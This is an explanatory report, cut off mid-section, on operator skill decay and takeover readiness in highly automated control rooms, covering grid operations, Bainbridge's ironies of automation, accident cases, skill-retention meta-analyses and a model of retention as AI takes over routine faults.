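# Operator skill decay and takeover readiness in highly automated control rooms

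## What does a control room operator do once most of the work is automated?

In a control room, a small crew of operators supervises a large technical process, such as a power grid, a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant. An airliner's cockpit serves the same purpose on a smaller scale. Operators used to open valves, start generators and hold a course largely by hand. Machines now do most of that work, while operators watch the process, adjust its targets and stand ready to take control when the machines fail.

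The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system performing on its own a function that a person used to perform. The definition applies to single functions rather than whole plants, which suits control rooms because few are entirely automatic or entirely manual. A grid control center is a clear example of this mixture. Its main task is to keep the power that generators feed into the network equal, at every moment, to the power that customers draw from it.

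### One shift at a grid control center

One such center, in Holyoke, Massachusetts, keeps electricity flowing to more than 15 million people in six US states, according to *ISO Minute* (2026), a notice from ISO New England, which runs the center. The organisation's *Running the Electric Power Grid* (2016) describes the room in more detail, as it was a decade ago. Six teams alternated 12-hour shifts, overseeing 8,600 miles of high-voltage line, more than 300 generators and 13 connections to neighbouring grids, none of which the organisation owned.

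The crew sat facing a digital wallboard, 60 feet wide and 15 feet high, that displayed a live map of the network. The map showed the output of each generator, the voltage of each major line, the size and direction of the power flows, and the frequency of the whole system. Side monitors carried the weather, lightning strikes and the news. The staff could call up more than 3,000 other screens from their desks. Nobody can watch them all, so what an operator sees at a given moment depends heavily on what the software highlights.

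Much of the shift followed a plan from the day before. A forecaster estimated the next day's demand hour by hour, using weather forecasts, past demand and the schedule of televised sport. Software selected the generators that offered power at the lowest price. On a typical spring day, demand climbed from about 10,200 megawatts at one in the morning to 14,300 by mid-morning, and peaked at 14,500 around seven in the evening. The forecaster also kept some generators in reserve, ready to deliver within 10 or 30 minutes.

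Some of the work needs no operator. The grid's alternating current must stay very close to 60 cycles per second. This frequency falls when customers draw more power than generators supply and rises when they draw less. It is measured every few seconds, according to ISO New England's *What We Do*, and automated signals then go to generators that can slightly raise or lower their output. Protective equipment on the lines also works without an operator, disconnecting a damaged line within a fraction of a second.

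Operators do other work themselves with the help of software. Every ten minutes, the operator at the load desk reran the program that balances supply and demand and sent revised instructions to the generators. The operator at the security desk ran simulations every few minutes to calculate what would happen if any of several hundred components failed, and the crew prepared a plan for each failure that would do serious harm. A third operator spent much of the shift contacting power stations to find out what each could deliver. The three rotated among the desks.

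Other countries divide the job differently. In Britain, NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes how teams split the balancing of supply and demand by time: one forecasts demand, another plans from 24 hours to four hours ahead, and a third handles the last four hours down to the second. Engineers in a separate control room operate the high-voltage network remotely and locate its faults, according to National Grid's *Our control centre*.

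### Supervisory control and its four stages

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A computer runs an inner loop, in which it repeatedly reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target and makes an adjustment. A person runs a slower outer loop, setting the target, checking that the computer holds it and intervening if it does not. In Holyoke, the frequency corrections form an inner loop, and the ten-minute review of the generators is part of an outer one. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on human error in industrial plants, pointed out that highly automated systems carry out their planned functions without human intervention but still need a large staff to maintain the conditions that allow this.

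Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate any of these stages and leave the others to people. Each stage can also be automated to a different extent. For example, software that helps to choose an action may list the options, recommend one of them, act unless the operator objects within a set time, or act first and report afterwards. The degree of automation rises when machines take on more stages or do more within a stage. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose this degree deliberately, because automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them.

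The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs New York State's grid from a control room with seven people on shift, and trains them in a smaller copy of that room. NYISO's *Conductors of the Electric Orchestra* (2018) describes one exercise there. At about 1 p.m., a section of line in the Hudson Valley trips, meaning it disconnects and can carry no power. Its load shifts at once to the lines around it, and the crew has to keep those lines within their limits.

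A chime sounds. Jeff Mullen, the operator responsible for the region, first identifies the sound, because different alarms have different tones. He then confirms that the event behind the alarm really happened. Next he ranks the problems. Lines that are already overloaded come first. After them come lines that are safe for now but would overload if one more component failed. Since NYISO cannot start or stop a generator itself, he telephones a utility and discusses how to shift the power. (A trainer behind soundproof glass played the utility.)

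Automation here is fairly low. Sensors and alarm software gather the information. Mullen does a good part of the analysis and chooses the response, and people carry it out over the telephone.

Now suppose the same line trips in a highly automated control room. Software detects the open line, recalculates the flows on the remaining lines, finds the cheapest change in generation that brings them all within limits, and sends new instructions directly to the power stations. The event appears in a log, which the operator may read some minutes later, but there is nothing left for the operator to do. In a common compromise between these two arrangements, the software works out a response and waits for approval. The operator still presses the button, but is now judging a recommendation and may never have formed an independent view of the grid.

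Grid organisations are moving along this scale. Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, describes how Nordic control rooms called up one type of reserve power mainly by telephone, and how a new system can activate it automatically. The change comes with a switch from hourly to 15-minute trading periods, which leaves less time for telephone calls.

These operators still do active work. Svensson interviewed 18 specialists in Nordic power production and transmission and collected questionnaires from 15 control room staff. Wind and solar power make the grid more volatile, and the respondents reported that their work had shifted from monitoring towards action. They also expected further automation to make it more passive again. One interviewee from grid transmission feared that operators who were less involved day to day would be uncomfortable when something went wrong and they had to step in.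 These are the expectations of a small group of people who know the work, not measurements of performance.

Most control room automation follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, so a specialist can trace any action back to the rule behind it. A learned AI system derives its behaviour from patterns in data. This lets it tackle problems for which nobody could write the rules, but there is no such rule to trace, and its errors are harder to foresee when conditions differ from that data. Grid organisations have begun to bring such systems towards the control room. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that would give operators in Texas real-time recommendations, and Ahmadi's *Volta programme* presents AI-powered dispatch of renewable generators for Britain.

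### Takeover

Takeover is the transfer of control from automation to a person. Operators may plan it, for instance when they switch off a function for maintenance, or a failure may force it on them. Takeover readiness is the ability of the people on shift to control the process in the time available, without the automation that has failed. Readiness depends on which automation has failed, because a crew might manage well without its demand forecast but badly without its alarms.

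A forced takeover involves three tasks, and Mullen's response to the tripped line contains all of them.

The operator has to notice when help is needed. An alarm makes this easy, but alarms are also automated and can fail along with the rest of the automation. If no alarm sounds, the operator must see from the readings that something is drifting. According to NYISO's *A Select Few*, Jon Sawyer, who manages control room operations in New York, looks for recruits who can spot patterns in the numbers that could mean trouble is coming.

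Then the operator has to work out what is wrong. Svensson gives the example of a sudden drop in generation, which might be caused by a technical failure, a change in the weather or something else, each calling for a different response. The operator must also work out what the automation has already done. If software has been raising the output of healthy generators for an hour to make up for a failing one, the frequency looks normal until no spare output remains. The operator then has to deal with the original fault on a grid without reserves.

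Finally, the operator has to act in time, and the time available depends on the process. Suppose a line can tolerate an overload for 15 minutes, and a reserve generator needs 10 minutes to reach the output that would relieve it. The crew then has five minutes to notice the overload, find its cause and call for the reserve. If noticing it takes four minutes, even a skilled crew has only one minute for the rest. In an aircraft close to the ground, the crew may have only seconds in total. Speed also depends on temperament. Sawyer remarks that not everybody can go straight from a calm, normal day to an emergency.

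Operators can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. They may spot a fault at once but misread its cause, or diagnose it correctly but make mistakes in a procedure they last used years ago. Evidence about one task therefore cannot be applied to the others without further argument. For example, an experiment that measures how quickly people detect a failure does not show whether they could have corrected it.

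### Routine faults and rare crises

The problem with the Hudson Valley line was a routine fault, one frequent and well understood enough for automation to handle from start to finish. According to NYISO, few people outside the control room would have known about it if it had been real. A rare crisis is an event the automation cannot handle. An operator may face one in a career, or none at all.

The difference between a routine event and a crisis is whether somebody foresaw the situation and prepared a response that a machine can execute, rather than the size of the event. The sudden loss of a large power station can be routine because grid organisations hold reserves for it, while a modest fault can cause a crisis if it happens when the alarm software is down. The simulations at the Holyoke security desk roughly illustrate this. The crew has a plan for each serious loss on the list but none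 for an unforeseen combination of losses, which software built around the list may handle badly or not at all.

Each improvement in automation also moves the boundary, so some faults that once needed an operator no longer do. This is usually the purpose, and on an ordinary day it makes the process safer and cheaper to run. But a crew that handles a tripped line by hand practices all three tasks of takeover under mild pressure, with little at stake. Mullen describes what operators build up over many such days as a "mental Rolodex" of problems and the responses that solved them.

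Formal training supplies some of the same experience. According to ISO New England, new operators at Holyoke trained for almost a full year in the classroom, on simulators and on the job, and then took a series of certification exams. New York's operators return to the simulator in their yearly training. But operators also learn a good deal during ordinary work. An interviewee from grid transmission told Svensson that operators get much of their training on shift because they still make the decisions, and that they would need more training elsewhere once a computer made the decisions for them.

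Operators remain responsible for noticing a failure, working out its cause and acting before time runs out, but their ability to do so may decline when they no longer practise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this difficulty in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", when the machines were far simpler.

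## What are the ironies of automation, and does the argument hold?

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, defined an irony as a set of circumstances that leads to the direct opposite of what people would expect. Engineers automated industrial plants partly because they saw operators as unreliable, but she argued that a more advanced control system may depend more on its operators, because they have to deal with whatever it cannot. Her paper mainly concerns process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. Forty years later, Google Scholar listed 2,826 works that cited it, according to the editorial *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*.

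The argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest.
2. The rest includes takeover.
3. Takeover requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and a current picture of the plant.
4. Operators get all three from being in control.

It follows that automation removes what operators need for a task that it still leaves to them.

### What a takeover requires

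Manual skill shows when operators move a process from one steady level to another, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators do this smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshoot, so the process swings around its target. The difference lies largely in knowing beforehand how far to move a control and when, and Bainbridge held that this judgement deteriorates without use. Operators who have only watched for years may therefore perform like beginners. They have to act and wait to see what happens, and if the readings swing, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their correction was too large. They also face this extra work when the process is already behaving abnormally, which calls for more skill than usual.

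Operators most need knowledge of the process when a fault is unfamiliar, because they must then work out a new response from their understanding of how the plant behaves. They recall this knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge argued that it develops only through use and feedback, so operators who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably understand and remember little of it.

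The operator's current picture of the process, which she called "working storage", includes predictions and decisions the operator has already made, such as when a tank will be full and which valve to open then, as well as readings. Building this picture takes time, which a sudden takeover doesn't allow. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

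### Checking a machine that does the job better

Some operators only have to watch the automation and call a supervisor if it fails, but the supervisor may be equally out of practice. Bainbridge cited research that people cannot stay attentive to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

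Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, but that goes too far, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, an operator who could not calculate the cheapest pattern of generation can still see that the computer's choice has overloaded a line. Bainbridge's point does hold for errors that produce plausible results.

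Automatic control can also hide a developing failure by correcting for it. Barry Strauch's 2017 retrospective, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, gives the example of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco. The uneven thrust pushed the nose towards the failed engine. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections, and the steady course hid how little margin remained. When the autopilot could correct no further, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The crew recovered control shortly before the aircraft would have hit the sea.

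Pilots already knew of similar problems when Bainbridge wrote. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) complained that autopilots failed too "gracefully" for crews to notice. They described a Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged unnoticed at 36,000 feet and which lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Bainbridge recommended that automation fail obviously and also monitor the process it controls for unusual movements.

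### Testing the premises

Designers sometimes have good reasons for what they automate, rather than leaving people an arbitrary set of tasks. Wiener and Curry mention the yaw damper, which stops an aircraft from swinging from side to side. Engineers automated this job because the motion is usually too fast for a pilot to control. But the argument still applies when designers divide the work well, because they cannot prepare a response to an event that nobody foresaw. If the process has to keep running, somebody must deal with that event.

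The argument is strongest for processes that cannot safely stop, because operators may have to keep a damaged plant running, which takes far more manual skill than shutting it down. An operator who only has to press a shutdown button needs almost no manual skill, but still needs to know when to press it.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that operators get their abilities from being in control, which is only partly true. Bainbridge's example of the shift change shows that people can learn the state of the plant before they touch the controls. They need time and a reason to think about the process, so a planned takeover should go better than a forced one.

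Automation that keeps working can help a crew in an emergency. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. They reported more planning when the aircraft had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think. These were the pilots' own reports, but they suggest that a crew's readiness depends on what is still automated as well as on what has failed.

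Operators also need some knowledge of the automation itself, which manual control does not teach. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) discusses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Software that the pilots did not know about pushed the nose down, and the manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training. Years of flying older aircraft by hand would not have taught them that the software existed.

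Hollnagel and Dekker also point to the assumption, which Bainbridge did not address explicitly, that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing anything else. This assumption holds only if the tasks do not interact. In a control room they do, because an operator who adjusts the process also learns about it.

A weaker form of the premise passes these tests. Everyday control gives operators practice and information as part of the job, and a company that automates it has to provide both in some other way. Bainbridge herself concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) likewise concludes that greater dependence on technology calls for more skilled and better practised people. Some later writers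 state the irony as a law. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) claims that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. Bainbridge's "may" is easier to defend, because a company can pay for the practice that automation removes.

### What later accidents bore out

Strauch helped investigate several of the accidents he discusses while working for the US National Transportation Safety Board. One involved the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander and alarms sounded, they raised the limit on how sharply the system could turn the ship. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge.

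The ship's turns grew larger. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, switched to manual steering, as operators are generally advised to do in unfamiliar situations. He made the turns worse and caused a growing oscillation. The ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. This closely resembles Bainbridge's description of an operator who takes over and sets the process into oscillation. But the clearest gap was in the mate's understanding of the situation, and it is unknown whether his steering skill had decayed.

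In 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled more than 800,000 gallons. Alarms sounded almost immediately in the control center in Edmonton, Canada, but for more than 17 hours the operators misdiagnosed them as signs of a harmless break in the flow of oil inside the pipe. Such a break is fixed by raising the pressure, so they restarted the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, and forced more oil out through the rupture. The supervisors they called in accepted the same wrong explanation, as one would expect from Bainbridge's remark about supervisors.

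Strauch also describes three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which the pilots failed to notice during the landing approach that their speed was wrong. Each crew had left speed control to an automatic throttle. The throttle malfunctioned in the first two cases, and in 2013 it had stopped controlling speed after a pilot reduced thrust by hand. The accidents support the claim that people monitor automation poorly. Trust in a reliable machine cannot fully explain the poor monitoring, since the throttle in the 1984 case had a history of recent malfunctions.

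A 1994 crash near Columbus, Ohio, shows that weak performance is not always due to skill decay. The captain let the speed fall too low while the autopilot flew the approach. He had previously failed two flight examinations, one involving a poorly flown instrument approach, and passed each on the second attempt. He usually let the autopilot fly such approaches, which concealed a weakness he had from the start.

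These cases show that takeovers can fail in the ways Bainbridge described. They cannot show how often this happens, because Strauch selected accidents that illustrated Bainbridge's points, and successful takeovers rarely lead to accident reports. They also do not show how the same crews would have performed after years of manual control.

### Objections

Simulators can replace some of the lost practice. Bainbridge preferred a short period of hands-on control in each shift, but proposed simulators for plants where managers would find that idea laughable. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, while fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Because nobody can program a simulator with unforeseen faults, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The Marshall operators had trained on simulators, but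 according to Strauch, the sessions had become routine and left them unprepared to recognise the rupture. Simulator practice also does not give operators knowledge of the plant's current state.

Automatic shutdown avoids the need for takeover, and Bainbridge recommended it wherever it is simple and inexpensive. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she considered a reliable automatic response essential, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that the plant should not be built. Her argument about takeover therefore applies only to processes that must keep running, such as an aircraft in flight, and to failures slow enough for people to affect the outcome. A power grid must also keep running, because shutting it down causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent.

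A broader objection is that automation may prevent more crises than it worsens. Nothing in the four premises rules this out. They concern how well an operator handles a takeover, and total risk also depends on how often takeovers occur. If automation reduced them from 100 a year to one, operators could become 50 times more likely to fail at each and still fail half as often. (The one that remains would probably be harder and more dangerous, which a full calculation has to include.)

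The accident record gives this objection some support. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. Strauch, writing in 2017, could name only one fatal commercial jet accident there since 2009. He also reports declines at refineries and nuclear plants. He attributes the improvement to several causes, including better training, oversight and equipment.

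Much of the equipment he credits alerts pilots to high ground, bad weather and other aircraft but leaves them in control. Wiener and Curry had already distinguished automated monitoring, in which a computer monitors the pilot, from automated control, in which the pilot monitors a computer. They reported a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain after US airlines had to install ground-proximity warnings in 1974. Bainbridge's argument mainly concerns automated control, so the success of warning devices does little to refute it. Their success does show that "more automation" is too broad an explanation for why operators become less ready.

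Under full automation, there would be no operators to take over. Bainbridge expected people to remain because automating some functions would cost more than it was worth, and because the public would reject dangerous systems without a human component. Wiener and Curry thought an airliner without a crew was technically feasible but politically unacceptable for the foreseeable future. These judgements depend on costs and public opinion, which can change.

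*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds a mathematical argument for removing the person. In its model, people treat an AI's advice as new evidence even when it partly repeats what they already know. Once the AI is capable enough, it makes better decisions alone than a person makes with its help. When the two share most of their information, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person. This supports automating decisions the AI can make well. But if an event is beyond the AI's abilities, removing the operator means nobody can take over, even poorly, so it helps only if the system can reach a safe state by itself.

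### The questions that need measurement

It follows logically that somebody must handle unforeseen events in a process that cannot stop. But we need evidence to know how quickly an unused skill fades, how much operators lose track of the process when they only watch it, and how much practice would preserve their skill or awareness. We also need evidence to test Bainbridge's suggestion that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later generations would lack. She supported these empirical claims with only a few studies.

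In 1980, Wiener and Curry listed how quickly skills are lost and how often they must be practiced among the open questions. They knew of no accident attributed to a loss of flying skill. Their evidence came from people who trained pilots and noticed a decline in those who relied heavily on automation. These trainers believed they had solved the problem by asking copilots to switch off the automatic systems for a while before moving to less automated aircraft. If so, practice restored the skill, but operators forced to take over from automation don't get the advance notice that those copilots had.

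One training manager said that good copilots became inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on a highly automated jet. His airline doubled their allotted training time on routes when they moved to an older aircraft. He was describing a change in attitude, and a test would have been needed to show whether their flying skill had also declined.

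## How fast do unused skills fade?

To measure how much skill people lose, psychologists test them at the end of training, keep them away from the task for days or months, and test them again. The period without practice is the retention interval, and the drop in performance across it is the skill decay.

The tests have little in common. One measures errors in a resuscitation drill, and another measures how long a soldier takes to assemble a machine gun. To combine the results, researchers convert each drop in performance into standard deviations. Suppose trained operators average 80 points on a fault-handling test, and about two-thirds of them score between 70 and 90. The standard deviation, which describes how widely scores spread around their average, is then 10 points. If the same operators average 70 a year later, they have lost one standard deviation. A drop of that size would move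 an operator from the 50th percentile of the original scores to about the 16th, or from the 90th to about the 61st.

This unit does not show whether 70 points is still good enough to run the plant safely. It also depends on how much people's scores differed to begin with. If training had brought everyone to nearly the same level, with a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same 10-point drop would be a loss of more than three standard deviations.

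### The measured rates

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools separate studies. It collected 189 data points from 53 articles and excluded 11 extreme values, leaving 178 that covered 8,719 participants. It reported almost no skill loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice.

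Their detailed results are less orderly. The average loss was 1.0 standard deviations within the first week and 1.5 in the second. It was only 0.65 for intervals of one to three months, then 1.4 for three to six months and about 1.3 beyond a year, though the last figure comes from only three data points. The dip probably reflects different tasks in the studies at each interval, since people do not regain a skill by going longer without practice. According to the paper, the average participant performed after a year at "less than 92% of their performance level". A drop of 1.4 standard deviations means that about 92% of the scores right after training were higher than the average score a year later, which is a much greater decline than the 8% loss the wording suggests.

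The kind of task made a large difference. Cognitive tasks, which involve perception, problem solving and decisions, showed an average loss of 1.15, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.0 and speed by only 0.32. These differences matter for takeover because diagnosing a plant fault is a cognitive task that requires accuracy. However, Arthur and colleagues averaged each kind of task over all retention intervals, so the comparisons could partly reflect differences in how long participants went without practice.

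Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, used far more data: 1,344 effect sizes, each a before-and-after difference in standard deviations, from 457 reports. They covered only skills that involve movement. They fitted a line relating the loss to the number of months without practice, rather than grouping studies by interval. Accuracy declined by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and scores that mixed the two each declined by 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

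An earlier version of the analysis shows where the half-loss figures come from. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, estimated that training had raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The fitted line starts with a loss of 0.25 and falls by almost 0.08 a month, so it reaches half of the original gain between six and seven months. Tatel's lines imply that the following shares of the training gain remain:

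| Months without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 18 | none | 32% | 31% |
| 24 | none | 12% | 16% |

The lower rows are much less certain than the upper ones. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main dataset, nearly half were shorter than a week, only 29 were longer than six months, and 14 were longer than a year. A curve fitted the accuracy data better than a straight line, but at some intervals it showed skill improving without practice, so Tatel rejected it as implausible. Accuracy declined more slowly per month in unpublished studies than in published ones.

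Time without practice explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy between studies, and 5% of the variation in speed. Two groups that have each gone six months without practicing different tasks may therefore have lost very different amounts of skill. The average rate is a reasonable starting point for an industry that hasn't measured its own skill decay, but a poor prediction for a particular crew.

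The two meta-analyses differ most for the first week. Tatel applied Arthur's method to movement skills alone, using studies published up to 1998, and found an average loss in accuracy of 0.13 within a week, compared with the 1.0 Arthur and colleagues had found across all their tasks. For intervals of six months to a year, the results were close, at 1.12 and 1.03. Tatel suggests that the first-week gap arose because the older analysis included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. If so, an operator may still handle a control competently some weeks after training but have forgotten a limit or a sequence that was only memorised.

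Separate figures for speed and accuracy can also mislead, because people trade one for the other. An operator who feels rusty may work slowly to avoid mistakes, so a test of accuracy would show little decay. In a real takeover, the same caution uses up the time available. Among the studies that measured both, losses in speed and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.16), so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

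### Overlearning and relearning

People retain a skill longer if they keep practising after reaching the required standard. Psychologists call this extra practice overlearning. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a procedure without error, five more attempts are 50% overlearning.

Arthur and colleagues list several reasons why overlearning, or practising a skill beyond initial mastery, might slow decay. The extra practice strengthens the link between a situation and the right response, and gives the trainee more feedback. It also makes the response more automatic, so it takes less attention, and builds confidence, which reduces stress in a later test. In a 1982 study by Schendel and Hagman, people who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun lost less of the skill. Driskell, Willis and Copper pooled the research on overlearning in 1992 and found a moderate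 benefit of 0.63 standard deviations.

Arthur and colleagues could not confirm that overlearning slows skill decay, largely because 83% of their data points included no information about it. Tatel suspects that skills last longer once people can perform them quickly and with little effort. Most training courses stop before that stage.

An operator who controlled a plant by hand for ten years has overlearned how to handle its common faults. A new operator in a highly automated control room may pass the same certification exam but rarely handle a fault afterward. The new operator's skill would probably fade faster, which gives some support to Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators.

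People also relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. The earliest evidence comes from experimenters who tested themselves. Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. Hill practised typing daily for five months, then tested how fast he could relearn it after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people's first attempts after the break usually fell short of their old level, but they regained it in less time than the original learning took.

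The two main explanations for the decay are that the memory of a movement weakens without use and that later learning interferes with retrieving it. In either case, some of the original learning survives, and practice only has to strengthen it or make it easier to retrieve. The typists also show why the "none" entries in the table should not be taken literally. Someone who once had a skill may show no advantage over a beginner on the first attempt at a test, but would overtake the beginner within days.

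Fast relearning helps most when the first few attempts do not matter. Tatel contrasts a returning cyclist, who can wobble at first without harm, with somebody giving resuscitation, whose first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. A forced takeover is more like resuscitation, while a planned one gives the operator time to warm up.

Relearning during the test also makes published decay rates look too low. Many studies report one score for a whole test session, even though people improve during the session. Tatel used the first attempt where possible, but often only the combined score was available. Of the 1,352 differences in the 2023 dataset, 378 showed better performance after the break than before it, and 122 of those followed breaks of more than a week. Some participants probably also practised during the break without the researchers recording it.

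### From trainees to experienced operators

None of these figures comes from a control room crew. The tasks include resuscitation, surgery, golf, juggling, tank gunnery and flying, but nothing from a power grid or a process plant. Tatel counted only skills that people had to carry out physically, so reciting a procedure or answering a multiple-choice test did not qualify. That definition excludes much of what Mullen did when the Hudson Valley line tripped, such as ranking the overloads and agreeing on a response over the telephone. Many participants had also only just learned the task.

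Experienced operators may lose skill more slowly than the averages suggest, because they have overlearned the common faults and do complex, real-world work. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks but only about 0.05 on real-world tasks. For military and transport tasks, probably the closest to control room work, the estimated monthly decline was near zero, although this rests on only 66 effect sizes. Skill at more complex tasks also tended to fade more slowly, at least on some measures, but Tatel could not separate the effect of complexity from that of real-world setting because the real-world tasks were also the more complex ones. Even occasional practice during the break slowed the loss of accuracy.

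There are also reasons to expect faster decay. Diagnosis is mainly cognitive, and Arthur and colleagues found larger losses for cognitive tasks. They also found that performance fell by 2.07 standard deviations when the later test conditions differed from those in training, and by 0.94 when they matched. The larger figure comes from only four data points, but it may be more relevant because a crisis seldom resembles the training session. Operators also get more experience with some tasks than others. An operator with 20 years on shift may have handled hundreds of tripped lines but restarted a dead network only in an exercise. At restarting a network, that operator is closer to a trainee than to an expert.

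Unused skills seem to decline over months rather than days or decades, and accuracy probably declines first. A company that wants a more exact figure for fault diagnosis, for example to schedule refresher training, would have to test its own operators.

### How retention changes when AI takes most of the practice

Automation usually makes practice less frequent rather than ending it, because it lengthens the time between faults. A simple model shows how much the longer gaps matter.

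Suppose an operator handles faults at random times, at an average rate of λ a month. Each fault restores the skill completely. Between faults the skill decays exponentially at rate k, so that after t months the operator keeps a share e^(−kt) of the training gain. At a randomly chosen moment, the time since the last fault has the probability density λe^(−λt). Averaging the retained share over all these possible times gives

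∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) · e^(−kt) dt = λ / (λ + k)

Average retention therefore depends on how the rate of practice compares with the rate of decay, and is exactly one half when the two rates are equal.

If the half-loss time for accuracy is 6.5 months, the decay rate k is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 6.5, or 0.107 a month. An operator who handles 12 faults a year has a λ of 1 fault a month, and average retention is 1/1.107, or about 0.90. If AI takes over nine in ten of those faults, λ falls to 0.1 and average retention to 0.1/0.207, or about 0.48.

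| Share of faults that AI handles | Faults left to the operator each year | Average retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.90 |
| Half | 6 | 0.82 |
| Three-quarters | 3 | 0.70 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Automation can remove the first half of the faults that operators handle with little loss of skill. Most of the loss occurs as the last few opportunities to practise disappear. A company that automates step by step could therefore see little change in its operators for years and wrongly conclude that the next step will be equally harmless.

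The average also doesn't show how much skill operators lose during long gaps between faults. With 12 faults a year, an operator almost never goes a full year without one. With 1.2 a year, there is a 30% chance at any given moment that the last fault was more than a year ago, in which case the operator keeps less than 28% of the gain. Spacing the same 1.2 faults a year evenly, at one every ten months, would raise the average to about 0.61.

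Both the exponential decay and the full restoration are assumptions. Tatel and Ackerman fitted a straight line. Replacing the exponential with a line that loses half the gain in 6.5 months and all of it in 13 gives averages of 0.92 and 0.44, so the shape of the decay matters little here. The rate of decay matters more, since exponential decay with the 13-month figure for speed of performance gives a fall from 0.95 to 0.65.

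The assumption that handling a fault fully restores skill is probably the most generous. A quick, easy fault may refresh only part of what an operator knows. If each fault restores half of the lost skill, the formula still works with λ halved, and retention falls from 0.82 to 0.32. Routine faults may also do nothing for skills needed only in a rare crisis, which would then decay at the same rate whether the operator or the AI handled the routine work.

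Retention in this model is the share of the gain from training that remains, not the chance that a takeover succeeds. An operator with a retention of 0.48 might manage an easy takeover that allows an hour but fail at one that allows five minutes.

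## What else do operators lose when they watch instead of act?

Operators can fail at a takeover even when their skills are intact. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) attributes three problems besides skill decay to supervising a process instead of controlling it: losing track of the process, failing to keep watching it and trusting the automation too much. Studies of aircraft cockpits have found that pilots can also misunderstand what the automation is doing.

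A hypothetical fault in a chemical plant helps separate these problems from skill decay. A reactor gives off heat, and an automatic controller holds it at 80°C by adjusting a valve on the cooling-water line. At 2 p.m. the valve is 40% open. A filter on the line then begins to clog, and the controller opens the valve another 20 percentage points each hour to maintain the flow. The temperature stays at 80°C until 5 p.m., when the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. The operator on shift handled this same fault well in a simulator last week, so skill decay would not explain a failure today.

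### Losing track of the process

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. At 4:30 p.m., a fully aware operator perceives that the valve is 90% open, comprehends that something is restricting the water and that little spare cooling is left, and projects that it will run out in about half an hour. An operator who knows only that the reactor is at 80°C has read the display correctly but missed the fault.

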